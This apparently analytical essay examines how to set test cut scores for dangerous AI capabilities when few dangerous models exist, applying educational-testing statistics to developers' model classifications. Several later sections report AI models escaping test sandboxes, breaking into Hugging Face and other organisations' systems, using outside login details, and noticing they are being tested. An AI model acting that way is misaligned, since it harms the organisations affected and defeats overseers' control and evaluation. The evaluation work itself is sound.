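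The older pass marks may not be equivalent either. In four of the six resit-style examinations, the small group's own data gave an overall pass mark about 5% higher than the full year's data did. The reason is unknown, but Homer and colleagues wonder whether examiners mark differently when they know that the candidates are weak and have more at stake.

Moreno-López and Hope (2022), in *Can borderline-regression method be used to standard set OSCEs in small cohorts?*, reached a similar conclusion with dental students at the University of Aberdeen, using examinations from 2017 to 2019 with 10 to 13 stations worth 25 marks each. Where examiners had used at least four of the five grades and R² was typically above 0.5, a station's pass mark was consistent from year to year, with a standard deviation of about one mark. Where they had used fewer grades and R² was low, pass marks varied so much that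 the same performance could pass a station in one year and fail it in another.

Moreno-López and Hope's simulation is less convincing. They drew bootstrap samples of 20, 150 and 1,000 students from their own small groups and found much higher error rates at 20, although this mattered less for good stations. But a sample of 1,000 drawn from about 20 real students only repeats those students, so it cannot show how 1,000 different students would have scored. Homer and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with about 300 students and drawing smaller samples. Moreno-López and Hope also describe taking the pass mark at the midpoint of the grading scale, which is 3 ("satisfactory"), whereas borderline is 2. If they applied that formula as written, their pass marks were a whole grade too high.

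### A large study with too few failures

Even with many examinees, either group can be too small. *Setting pass scores for assessment of technical performance by surgical trainees* (De Montbrun and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways to set pass marks on an eight-station practical skills examination for first-year surgical residents. According to a follow-up, *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency*, the pass marks came from 513 residents examined over ten years. Jørgensen and colleagues report that De Montbrun's team still could not use contrasting groups in some cases because too few residents were incompetent.

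Jørgensen and colleagues explain why this shortage is common. Validity studies of simulators can recruit complete novices because mistakes on a model colon don't hurt anyone. Clinics cannot let novices practise on patients, so most of the people they can assess have already been selected and trained. Borderline-group methods are then more practical, but they often need a large sample to get enough people graded as borderline. Examiners who don't know the procedure well are also more likely to choose that grade.

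Some examiners with very few candidates have considered doing without a cut score. *Managing very small scale objective structured clinical examinations* (Gray, Darling-Pomranz and colleagues, 2023) describes an examination for physician associates with two examiners at each station. One used the existing mark scheme with an Angoff pass mark, and the other used a scheme based on overall ratings. The two examiners agreed fairly well about the candidates, and Gray and colleagues suggest that overall ratings alone might be enough to decide who passes. A cut score saves work when thousands of people will take a test, but with only a handful, examiners can judge each one directly, as long as they can watch the candidate perform the relevant task.

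### A few test-takers against a panel of experts

Small groups give uncertain cuts. An Angoff cut comes from experts' judgments of the questions, so its error doesn't depend on the number of examinees. But experts are often poor judges of how hard a question is, and even a tiny amount of examinee data can be more informative than their judgments.

*How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) compares experts' judgements of question difficulty with estimates from a few pupils' answers. It uses six mathematics papers from the GCSE, the examination most pupils in England take at about 16. In an earlier study, experts had compared the questions, and a statistical model had turned their comparisons into a ranking of difficulty. More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper, so Benton knew how hard the questions really were. The experts' ranking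 correlated with true difficulty at between 0.26 and 0.57 across the six papers. Benton then estimated difficulty from the answers of between one and ten randomly chosen pupils, repeating each draw 100 times. In most cases, a single pupil's answers were about as informative as the experts' ranking, and the answers of five pupils were virtually always better.

The experts' ranking was barely useful. Benton used it to predict the average score on each question, as a percentage of the marks available, and was typically wrong by about 20 points. Guessing that every question was of average difficulty would have been wrong by about 22 points.

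This helps testers with few examinees, but it concerns only the difficulty of questions. A cut score also depends on a decision about how much ability is enough, and five pupils' answers contain no information about that. The pupils were also random members of the population for whom the exam papers were written, whereas five available AI models are not a random sample of the models that will be just capable enough to be dangerous.

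In *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, Bramley (2020) used data from 15,731 real examinees to simulate two ways an examination board could find the cut score on one 60-mark test equivalent to an existing cut on another. In the first, experts estimated how borderline examinees would do on each question. In the second, 90 examinees took each test, and everyone also took a short common test, which was used to adjust for differences in ability between the two groups.

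For a cut near the bottom of the scale, the 90 randomly chosen examinees gave a typical error of 1.8 marks. The experts' error was 2.3 marks when their estimates had a correlation of 0.6 with the true difficulties, which Bramley considers realistic, and 1.25 when it was 0.9, which he considers very optimistic. So examinee data beat realistic experts, but by less than Benton's result might suggest. Part of the reason is that the simulation favoured the experts by assuming that their estimates were right on average and spread out correctly, whereas judges tend to overrate the difficulty of easy questions and underrate that of hard ones. Homer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the physician associates' first-year examination in 2018, where the Angoff panel's pass marks for the stations covered a range of 19 percentage points, while those from borderline regression covered 39.

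The 90 examinees lost their advantage when they were not independent. When Bramley took 30 pupils from each of three schools instead of 90 at random, the typical error rose from 1.8 marks to 2.5, slightly larger than the realistic experts' error. Pupils from the same school share teachers and lessons, so each additional one adds less information. The variance of the cuts about doubled, so 90 pupils from three schools gave only about as much information as 40 to 45 unrelated ones. Successive versions of one company's AI model probably have more in common than schoolmates do.

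## What can be calculated when one group is empty?

Suppose a developer has tested enough safe AI models to know that they average 40 on a test of dangerous ability, with a standard deviation of 10, but has found no more than two dangerous models.

### From a few dangerous models to none

With no dangerous model, the midpoint formula (L + H)/2 can't be calculated, because L, the safe models' average, is 40 but H, the dangerous models' average, is unknown. Any cut score above 40 is right for some value of H. For example, 55 is right if dangerous models average 70, and 65 is right if they average 90. Testing more safe models would give a more precise estimate of L but no reason to prefer 55 to 65. Logistic regression fails too, because the share of dangerous models is zero at every score. Borderline regression doesn't need a borderline group, but it needs examinees with at least two different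 grades, and here every model gets the same one.

With only one dangerous model, its score is the estimate of H, but the spread can't be estimated. The model's score equals the group mean, so the usual formula for the standard deviation divides zero by zero. The developer has to use the safe models' standard deviation instead. If the dangerous model scores 60, the cut is 50. By the formula for the standard error of a cut score, the error is 5 points even with an unlimited number of safe models, so the 95% range runs from 40, the score of an average safe model, to 60, the score of the dangerous one.

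Borrowing the standard deviation is a guess, and in the colonoscopy study it would have been wrong by a factor of two. Such an error matters less than the missing mean, though. If dangerous models had a standard deviation of 20, the curves would cross at about 52 instead of 50.

### When two tiny groups do not overlap

When there are only a few dangerous models, the scores of safe and dangerous models may not overlap, and logistic regression then has no best answer, as happened in New Hampshire's small districts. Suppose, unrealistically, that nine safe models all score 40 and one dangerous model scores 60. With the cut at 50 and a slope of 0.1, the regression gives each model a 73% probability of belonging to its actual class. That probability rises to 99.3% with a slope of 0.5 and 99.995% with a slope of 1. A steep enough slope brings it just as close to 100% with the cut at 42 or 58.

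Statisticians call this separation. A finite solution exists only if no score divides the two classes perfectly, a result that *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* credits to Albert and Anderson. Software does not always report the problem. Programs refine their estimates step by step and use different rules for when to stop, so their estimates can differ considerably on the same data, according to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*. A developer could therefore get a precise-looking cut score that depends on which program it used.

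Separation often occurs by chance in small samples. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) describes a study of intestinal parasites in European birds. None of the 17 seed-eating birds in the first data set had parasites, so the regression could not estimate the effect of diet. After the researchers collected more birds, 2 of 30 seed-eaters had parasites. Investigators are commonly advised to collect more data until the separation goes away. In simulations, Šinkovec and colleagues found that following this advice could require almost 12 times the original sample on average, and that Firth's correction was usually more efficient.

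Firth's correction penalises extreme estimates. In the simplest tables it amounts to adding half an examinee to every cell. At a score of 40, the developer's table would then have 9.5 safe models and 0.5 dangerous ones, and at 60 it would have 0.5 safe models and 1.5 dangerous ones. The odds of being dangerous are 1 to 19 at 40 and 3 to 1 at 60, and a straight line through the logarithms of these odds reaches even odds at 54.6. That cut score is usable, but it depends heavily on the added half-models. It also depends on the mix of models in the sample, as it always does with logistic regression. With 99 safe models instead of nine, the cut score would be 56.6.

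Firth's correction cannot replace a group that is completely missing. If the developer has ten safe models, five scoring 30 and five scoring 50, and no dangerous ones, the corrected odds of being dangerous are 1 to 11 at both scores. The fitted line is flat and never reaches even odds. The correction also almost never detected a real effect in the hardest of the simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues, where only about eight of the 80 people were in the rarer class. A developer setting a cut for dangerous AI models would usually have fewer than eight dangerous models.

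### A line drawn from the safe group alone

A developer could ask whether a new model's score would be unusual for a safe model, instead of asking which class the model belongs to. This needs only the safe group. Conformal anomaly detection is a general statistical method for such questions. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) introduces the method and software for using it.

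The simplest version flags any new model that scores higher than every safe model tested so far. Suppose n safe models have been tested and the new one is also safe. If the new model is interchangeable with the old ones, so that the order in which they arrived carries no information, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The false alarm rate is therefore 1/(n + 1). This holds for any distribution of scores, so the developer does not have to assume normal curves.

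The same argument works for scores below the top. The p-value, the probability that a safe model would do at least this well, is

p = (number of safe models scoring at least as high as the new one + 1)/(n + 1).

The developer flags the new model if p is at or below the false-alarm rate it will accept. With nine safe models, p is always at least 1/10, so a developer who wants a 5% rate cannot flag any model, however high its score. The developer needs at least 19 safe models for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

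These rates are averages over all the reference groups a developer might have tested. Bates, Candès and colleagues warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that someone with an unlucky group can get too many false alarms every time they use it. With 19 safe models, the true rate is above 10% if none of the 19 came from the top tenth of safe models. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5% needs 59 safe models.

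Reusing the line also produces more false alarms. If a developer compares ten new safe models with the same 19 old ones, the chance that at least one scores above all 19 is 10/29, or 34%.

Wrongly putting a dangerous model in the safe group is worse for safety, because it sets the line too high and too few models trigger an alarm. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves a version of this. If the mislabelled model has the best score in the group, the simple rule will not flag any later dangerous model unless it scores even higher. This mislabelling is easy to do, because "safe" often means only that no one has yet found evidence of danger.

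With fewer than 19 models, the developer can still draw a 5% line by assuming that safe models' scores follow a normal curve. Psychologists face this problem when they compare a single unusual patient with a few healthy people. Their test, due to Crawford and Howell, treats the patient as a group of one that adds nothing to the estimate of spread. The formula, as given in the genetics paper *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, is

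t = (new score − mean)/(s × √((n + 1)/n)),

where s is the standard deviation of the comparison group. The tester compares t with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal curve when n is small. For ten safe models with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the 5% line is at 59. A developer who ignored the small sample and used an ordinary normal curve would put the line at 56 and get false alarms 7.6% of the time. In *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who tastes words, the researchers chose the Crawford–Howell test for this reason, because ordinary z-scores make a case look more abnormal than it is when there are fewer than about 50 people to compare it with. With only three safe models the line would be at 74, which is so high that it might miss most dangerous models.

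### Why progress breaks the line

All of this assumes that the new model is interchangeable with the old ones. AI models are not, because developers build each one to be better than the last. Hennhöfer and colleagues give time-ordered data as a standard example of where the assumption fails.

Mathematicians have worked out what happens instead, because the question is the same as how often a series sets a record. In a series without a trend, the chance that the nth entry is a record is 1/n. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, analyse a series that improves by the same amount at each step. The chance of a record then usually stops falling and settles at a constant. For one common bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the exact chance is

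(1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−cn)),

where c is the improvement per step, in units of about 0.78 standard deviations. The table applies this to the twentieth model in a series in which every model is safe.

| Average improvement from one model to the next | Chance that the twentieth model sets a record |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One tenth of a standard deviation | 13% |
| Half a standard deviation | 47% |
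| One standard deviation | 72% |

Even a small upward trend makes new records more frequent. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012), in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, report that a European weather station set on average 17 daily heat records a year in data for 1976 to 2005, and attribute five of them to warming. The other 12 are about what chance would produce, since each of 365 calendar days has a 1 in 30 chance of a record in the thirtieth year. Temperatures were rising by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation a year. Successive AI models probably improve much faster than that on most tests, so a developer using the line would get an alarm for perhaps half of new models, even if all of them were harmless.

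*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) allows for a trend by giving recent cases more weight than old ones, which limits the damage when the data drift. But weighting requires more data than a developer of AI models has. If each model counts 0.8 times as much as the next newer one, all the old models together never count for more than four times as much as the new model. A new model that beats them all then has a p-value of at least 1/5, so it could never fall below a 5% threshold.

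A developer could also fit a trend to the safe models' scores and flag a new model only if it scores above the trend. That would reduce the false alarms, but it would test whether a model scores unusually high rather than whether it is dangerous. If ability rises steadily, the first dangerous model may score on the trend and not be flagged.

The deeper problem is that the line tests whether a model differs from the safe ones, and a model can differ without being dangerous. In the driving example, an office that had tested only unready learners could notice that a new learner had outscored all of them, but that learner might still be far from ready. The unready learners' scores don't show how much better a safe driver has to be. So a score above the line is a reason to look for other evidence about the model, such as an uplift study, but the line can't serve as the cut score for a capability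 threshold.

### A model that expects progress

The conformal methods try to avoid assumptions about dangerous models, whereas *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) states its assumptions explicitly. In the paper's model, danger rises over time along a single scale, and tests for a given level of danger detect it at some rate. An AI system's estimated danger is the highest level that any test has detected. The model leaves out false positives, so this estimate can be too low but not too high.

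The chance of missing a threshold crossing altogether is e raised to minus the sum of the detection rates at all the levels above the threshold that the system has reached. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is at 5 on a scale that ends at 10. If the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, the sum is 2.5 and the chance of missing the crossing is 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built tests for such dangerous systems, the sum is 0.9 and the chance rises to 41%. Tests aimed at current models may work well on those models and still fail to detect capabilities just past the threshold.

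This is a useful way to think about false negatives, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing group. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. A detection rate depends on how dangerous systems score on a test, which a developer without any such systems doesn't know.

### Belief in place of the missing group

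Experts can supply the missing information by stating where they think dangerous models would score and how sure they are. The developer can then use that belief as the second curve in a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a belief expressed as probabilities and revises it as data arrive. Firth's correction does something similar. Its penalty is mathematically the same as starting with the Jeffreys prior, a belief that statisticians like because it adds little information. But if the data include only one dangerous model, even a little information affects the result, so the developer might as well use a belief that someone actually holds.

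Return to the safe models with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and suppose that dangerous models have the same standard deviation and an unknown mean. One panel of experts thinks the mean is probably about 70. They are unsure, and express this as a standard deviation of 15, so they would not be surprised by anything from 40 to 100. A dangerous model's score then varies for two reasons: models differ from their group's mean, and nobody knows what that mean is. The variances add up, giving 10² + 15² = 325, so the second curve has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 18.0. The curves cross where

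(x − 40)²/(2 × 10²) − (x − 70)²/(2 × 18.0²) = ln(18.0/10),

which gives a cut score of 54.0. Another panel, equally unsure, thinks that dangerous models would average about 90. Its cut is 59.9.

The experts' uncertainty lowered both cuts. If the second panel had been certain that the mean was 90, the cut would have been the midpoint, 65. Because the panel thinks dangerous models might score much lower, a score of 62 is more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a safe one.

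Now suppose that evidence from outside the test confirms that one model is dangerous, and it scores 60. Each panel moves its estimate of the mean towards 60. The weight on the new score is 15²/(15² + 10²), or 69%, so the first panel's estimate falls from 70 to 63.1 and the second panel's from 90 to 69.2. The standard deviation of each panel's belief about the mean shrinks from 15 to 8.3. Repeating the calculation gives cuts of 51.5 and 53.9, so one confirmed case has reduced the gap between the panels' cuts by about 60%, from 5.9 points to 2.4.

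How much we can learn from a case depends on how confident the experts were. The last two rows of the table show panels that gave the same estimates but were three times as confident.

| Experts' belief about the mean of dangerous models | Cut before any confirmed case | Cut after one dangerous model scores 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 70, standard deviation 15 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| 90, standard deviation 15 | 59.9 | 53.9 |
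| 70, standard deviation 5 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| 90, standard deviation 5 | 63.9 | 61.2 |

The confident panels start 9.3 points apart and end 7.5 apart. The last one sets a cut of 61.2, which would classify the only confirmed dangerous model as safe. A developer who uses this method should ask experts for wide ranges and distrust a cut that misclassifies the only confirmed case.

All of these cuts assume, as before, that the relative harm of the two errors offsets the relative shares of safe and dangerous models. If half of all models were dangerous and missing one were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the first panel's cut before any confirmed case would fall from 54 to 37, and the second panel's from 60 to 52. At 37, the test would flag about six in ten safe models. Debating the share of dangerous models and the relative harm of missing one could matter more than debating where dangerous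 models would score.

The expected error rates also rest on the panels' beliefs. The second panel's curve implies that a cut of 59.9 would miss about 5% of dangerous models. If the first panel were exactly right and dangerous models averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 10, the same cut would miss 16%. With no dangerous models to test, the developer could not tell which figure was correct.

An Angoff panel also guesses how a barely dangerous model would do, and its experts know as little as those in the Bayesian version. The Bayesian version adds a rule for how far to move the cut when a dangerous model appears, whereas an Angoff cut stays the same unless someone reconvenes the panel.

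That rule treats the confirmed model as a random member of the dangerous group, which is doubtful. If ability rises steadily, the first model to cross the threshold is probably one of the weakest dangerous models there will ever be, so its score understates the group's mean. This error is on the safe side because it lowers the cut. The error is more serious if the model was noticed for doing something spectacular. Its score is then probably high for the group, and the cut will be too high to catch weaker models that are also dangerous.

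## Which AI models could serve as examinees?

The Bayesian calculation requires at least one model that someone has shown to be dangerous without using the test. Several models released since 2025 look like candidates. The number of examinees they provide depends on how we decide whether two sets of scores come from one examinee or two.

### What counts as one examinee

A tester can run the same AI model through a test many times, and each run gives a slightly different score. Suppose dangerous models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run. If a developer runs a single dangerous model once and uses its score to estimate H, the average of all dangerous models, the standard error is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points. Averaging a hundred runs reduces it only to 10.0, because the extra runs measure that model's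 ability very precisely but don't add examinees.

Developers also save snapshots, which are copies of a model at different points in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a published account of the model and its tests, describes several. Some had full safety training, and others were "helpful-only", meaning Anthropic had removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic kept the highest score any snapshot reached.

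Taking the best score from several snapshots on each test is sensible for a developer who mainly fears missing a danger, but the combined scores may not describe any single model. It also raises the scores. If five snapshots are equally able and their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 6 points above the average. A new model scored this way would have an advantage of about 6 points against a cut score derived from single scores, so the reference models and the new model need the same scoring rule.

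Two model names can also refer to one examinee. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable is for the public and has safeguards that block risky biology and cybersecurity requests. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users of Mythos. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, so the two models count as one examinee.

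A careless test of the public version could even score a different model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the older Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests.

Different models from one developer are separate examinees but not independent ones. Statisticians correct for this with r, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between families, here developers, rather than between members of the same family. If each developer has m models in the group, then

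effective number of examinees = number of models/(1 + (m − 1) × r).

For Bramley's pupils from three schools, r works out to about 0.04. Models from one company share code, training data and often a common starting point, so their r is probably much higher. Nobody knows r for dangerous models, but if it were 0.8, four models from one developer would count as 1.2 examinees and twelve models from three developers as 3.5. At that r, one developer's models could never count as more than 1/r = 1.25 examinees, however many versions it released.

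Even this is generous, because the formula treats different developers' models as unrelated. Developers train on much of the same public text. Anthropic's training data also include text generated by other models, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has complained about outsiders training models on Claude's outputs without permission.

### Models that developers have already classified

The best-documented candidate for the dangerous group is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released it in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), stricter safeguards for models that have reached the company's weapons threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on proxy tests, and that some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. But Anthropic called the step a precaution. It had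 not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and said it might withdraw them.

Nine months later, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. So the ASL-3 label means that Anthropic could not show the model to be safe, not that it had shown the model to be dangerous. The instructors in the driving example left out learners they had not watched for long enough, and by that rule Opus 4 belongs in neither group.

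In one of Anthropic's own trials, participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7, which both had the ordinary safeguards. With Opus 4 as the dangerous group and the two Sonnets as the safe group, the midpoint formula gives a cut of about 2.07. Anthropic's line for ASL-3 in this trial was 2.8, so Opus 4's ratio was on the safe side with the Sonnets'. But the trial could not show which side Opus 4 belongs on, because a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which is within the 13-point margin that Anthropic gives for Opus 4's score.

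If Opus 4 is safe, treating it as dangerous lowers H, which lowers the cut. The developer would get more false alarms but miss fewer dangerous models, which is the better error to make.

Since then, Anthropic has used Opus 4 as a reference point, requiring ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities are similar or greater, based on automated tests. Later models have also served as reference points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not go beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic judged that Opus 5's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, so it applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8.

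The table includes two newer labels, CB-1 and CB-2. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

| Model | Anthropic's classification | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3, as a precaution | Better test results than Sonnet 3.7, and outside testers' reports |
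| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | ASL-3 | General capability at least similar to Opus 4's |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Risk judged no higher than Mythos 5's |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | CB-1, not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Automated tests and tests run by people |

### When test scores choose the groups

All four classifications depend on test results or on comparison with a model classified by test results, so a contrasting-groups study using these models would be circular.

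Good results can hide the circularity. Anthropic's February 2026 report gives scores on two long virology tasks, each with an ASL-3 threshold of 0.8. The best models with ordinary safeguards scored 0.76 and 0.635, and the best with ASL-3 safeguards scored 0.89 and 0.912. The threshold falls between the two classes on both tasks, which would happen if the tasks measured danger well, but also if Anthropic had sorted the models by their scores on tasks like these.

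Anthropic does not follow its scores mechanically. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and its targets were simulated people. Human judgment adds information that no single score contains, but it is hard for anyone else to check. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

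A developer can reduce the circularity by keeping one test out of the classification. For example, a company could sort its models with five tests, then use the groups to set a cut score on a sixth. The calculation is then no longer circular in the narrow sense, and the company's existing judgment carries over to the new test, which is useful when an old test has become too easy. But if the five tests put the line in the wrong place, the cut score on the sixth will be wrong too.

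Many of the scores such a study would need are also missing. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trial for models below the frontier whose class is in doubt. It did not run the weapons-planning trial on Opus 4.6, and its report gives Opus 4's result instead. The most capable models therefore lack scores on one of the tests closest to the threat. Medical researchers have a similar problem, called verification bias, when whether a patient gets the definitive test depends on earlier results.

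Comparing models by general capability could also put a model in the safe group when it is average overall but exceptional in one dangerous field. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the Mythos model that preceded Opus 4.8 seemed much stronger in cybersecurity than its other abilities would suggest.

Labels also go out of date when a developer rewrites its threshold. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed its novel weapons threshold from models that could significantly help attackers to models that could substitute for scarce human experts. thezvi considers the new version strictly harder to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research. A model close to the old threshold may be far below the new one, so the developer has to sort its models again after each change.

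### Models tied to real break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own test records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

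These events happened during tests, but the evidence they provide doesn't depend on test scores. A high score on a hacking exercise suggests that a model could break into a company, whereas models actually broke into Hugging Face. The models involved are therefore the first good candidates for a dangerous group sorted by outside evidence, at least in cybersecurity.

But a break-in depends on more than ability. The models needed a route to the internet, and a more able model in a better-sealed environment would have caused no incident. They were also working on hacking tasks, and a model asked to summarise contracts would have had little reason to attack anything. Safeguards matter too, because developers often switch them off to measure the most a model can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington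 research institute, makes the general point that danger arises from a model's skills together with the person using it, the task and the surroundings.

A model's tendency to break rules can also change independently of its skill. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used login details or files from outside it, according to Help Net Security.

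| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or login details |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Sorting models by their incidents could easily have put Mythos 5 in the dangerous group and Mythos 5.2 in the safe one, even though Mythos 5.2 would be the more dangerous model if an attacker told it to break in. Mythos 5.2's low incident rate also may not carry over to real use. The outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned the possibility of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

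Researchers can therefore use incidents to place a model in the dangerous group, but they can't place a model in the safe group just because it has no known incidents. Anthropic found its three cases only because it went back and looked. Other developers' models may have similar incidents in records that nobody has reviewed.

The Hugging Face intrusion also affects whether GPT-6 Astra could serve as an examinee. In September 2026, six weeks after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI named Astra its first model at Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework. If OpenAI relied on scores from hacking exercises, Astra can't help to set the cut score for those exercises. If it relied partly on what its models had done to a real company, Astra is a better reference examinee than Claude Opus 4 was. A tester would need to know how much weight OpenAI gave each kind of evidence.

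Authorised work on real systems is a cleaner source of evidence, because the tester controls the access and the instructions. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, as saying that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities as Mythos 5.1 in their respective scanning campaigns. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so his praise is not neutral. Bug counts are also a flawed measure, because Grinstead says each round of scanning has left fewer and subtler bugs for the next, which makes the task harder for later models.

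### Models trained to be dangerous

If dangerous models are scarce, a developer could try to make one. The mildest way is to use a helpful-only model, a version without refusals that most developers already use for testing. Removing refusals reveals ability the model already has without adding any. A model that could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but refuses a third of those scores 40, and a cut score based on such results would partly reflect how often models refuse. Both the reference models and the new model should be tested in their helpful-only form.

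OpenAI went further in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model with open weights that anyone can download and retrain. To anticipate what others might do with the model, the company tried to make it as dangerous as possible, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. It trained the model with a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats, and in a coding environment on hacking puzzles. The retrained model still did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had placed below its High level in both fields.

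The study was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it didn't produce a dangerous examinee. It added one more model to the safe group by comparing that model with o3, which had also been classified largely by tests. Even if the retrained model had beaten every earlier one, OpenAI would still have needed outside evidence that it was dangerous.

Purpose-trained models may not resemble the models that a developer has to judge. Anthropic says that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity and that any cybersecurity skill it has probably comes from general improvement. A purpose-trained model gets its skill from practice on tasks much like the test. Suppose this practice adds 20 points to a model's score but nothing to what it can do in the real world. If the dangerous group consists of purpose-trained models, H is 20 points too high and the midpoint is 10 points too high. An equally dangerous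 general-purpose model, without the 20 extra points, is then more likely to fall below the cut.

AI models are more useful as examinees in pairs. A developer can take two copies of one model and train only one of them on dangerous material. The copies differ in nothing else, so if they score about the same, the test probably doesn't measure what the training added. This comparison checks the test but can't set a cut score, because neither copy is known to be above or below the threshold.

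### How much is known in each field

In cybersecurity, some models are now known to be dangerous, because models from two developers have broken into real organisations. By the formula for related examinees, with r at 0.8, they count for at most 2.5 independent examinees, however many models took part. The break-ins show that these models could get into particular systems under particular conditions, but not that they could get into a well-defended power grid. A developer whose threshold describes attacks on critical infrastructure therefore has less outside evidence than one whose threshold describes any unaided intrusion.

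In biology and chemistry the statement still holds for anything beyond test results. Developers treat several models as able to help a novice make a known weapon, but no published evidence shows that anyone has made one with a model's help. Laboratory results have been weak. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person pilot that found no benefit from Claude, and CSIS cites a 153-person trial in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage task.

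Real misuse provides some outside evidence, but mostly about the users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. WDBO, an American radio station, describes a request for help in making a virus more harmful. Such a request shows that someone thought the model might be useful, but not whether they were right, and nobody will find out because Anthropic blocked the users.

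For nuclear weapons, CSIS points out that a model cannot supply enriched uranium, specialised facilities or a state's authority. A model might help a country that already has a nuclear industry, but no event has shown whether it would.

AI research is the field where people can watch a model do the actual job, as the driving instructors watched their learners. Anthropic once defined its threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In a survey for the Opus 4.5 system card, all 18 participants, who were among the model's heaviest users, said it could not do this. This evidence from outside the tests puts Opus 4.5 in the lower group. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most of its tests had become too easy, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent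 organisation that measures what AI models can do.

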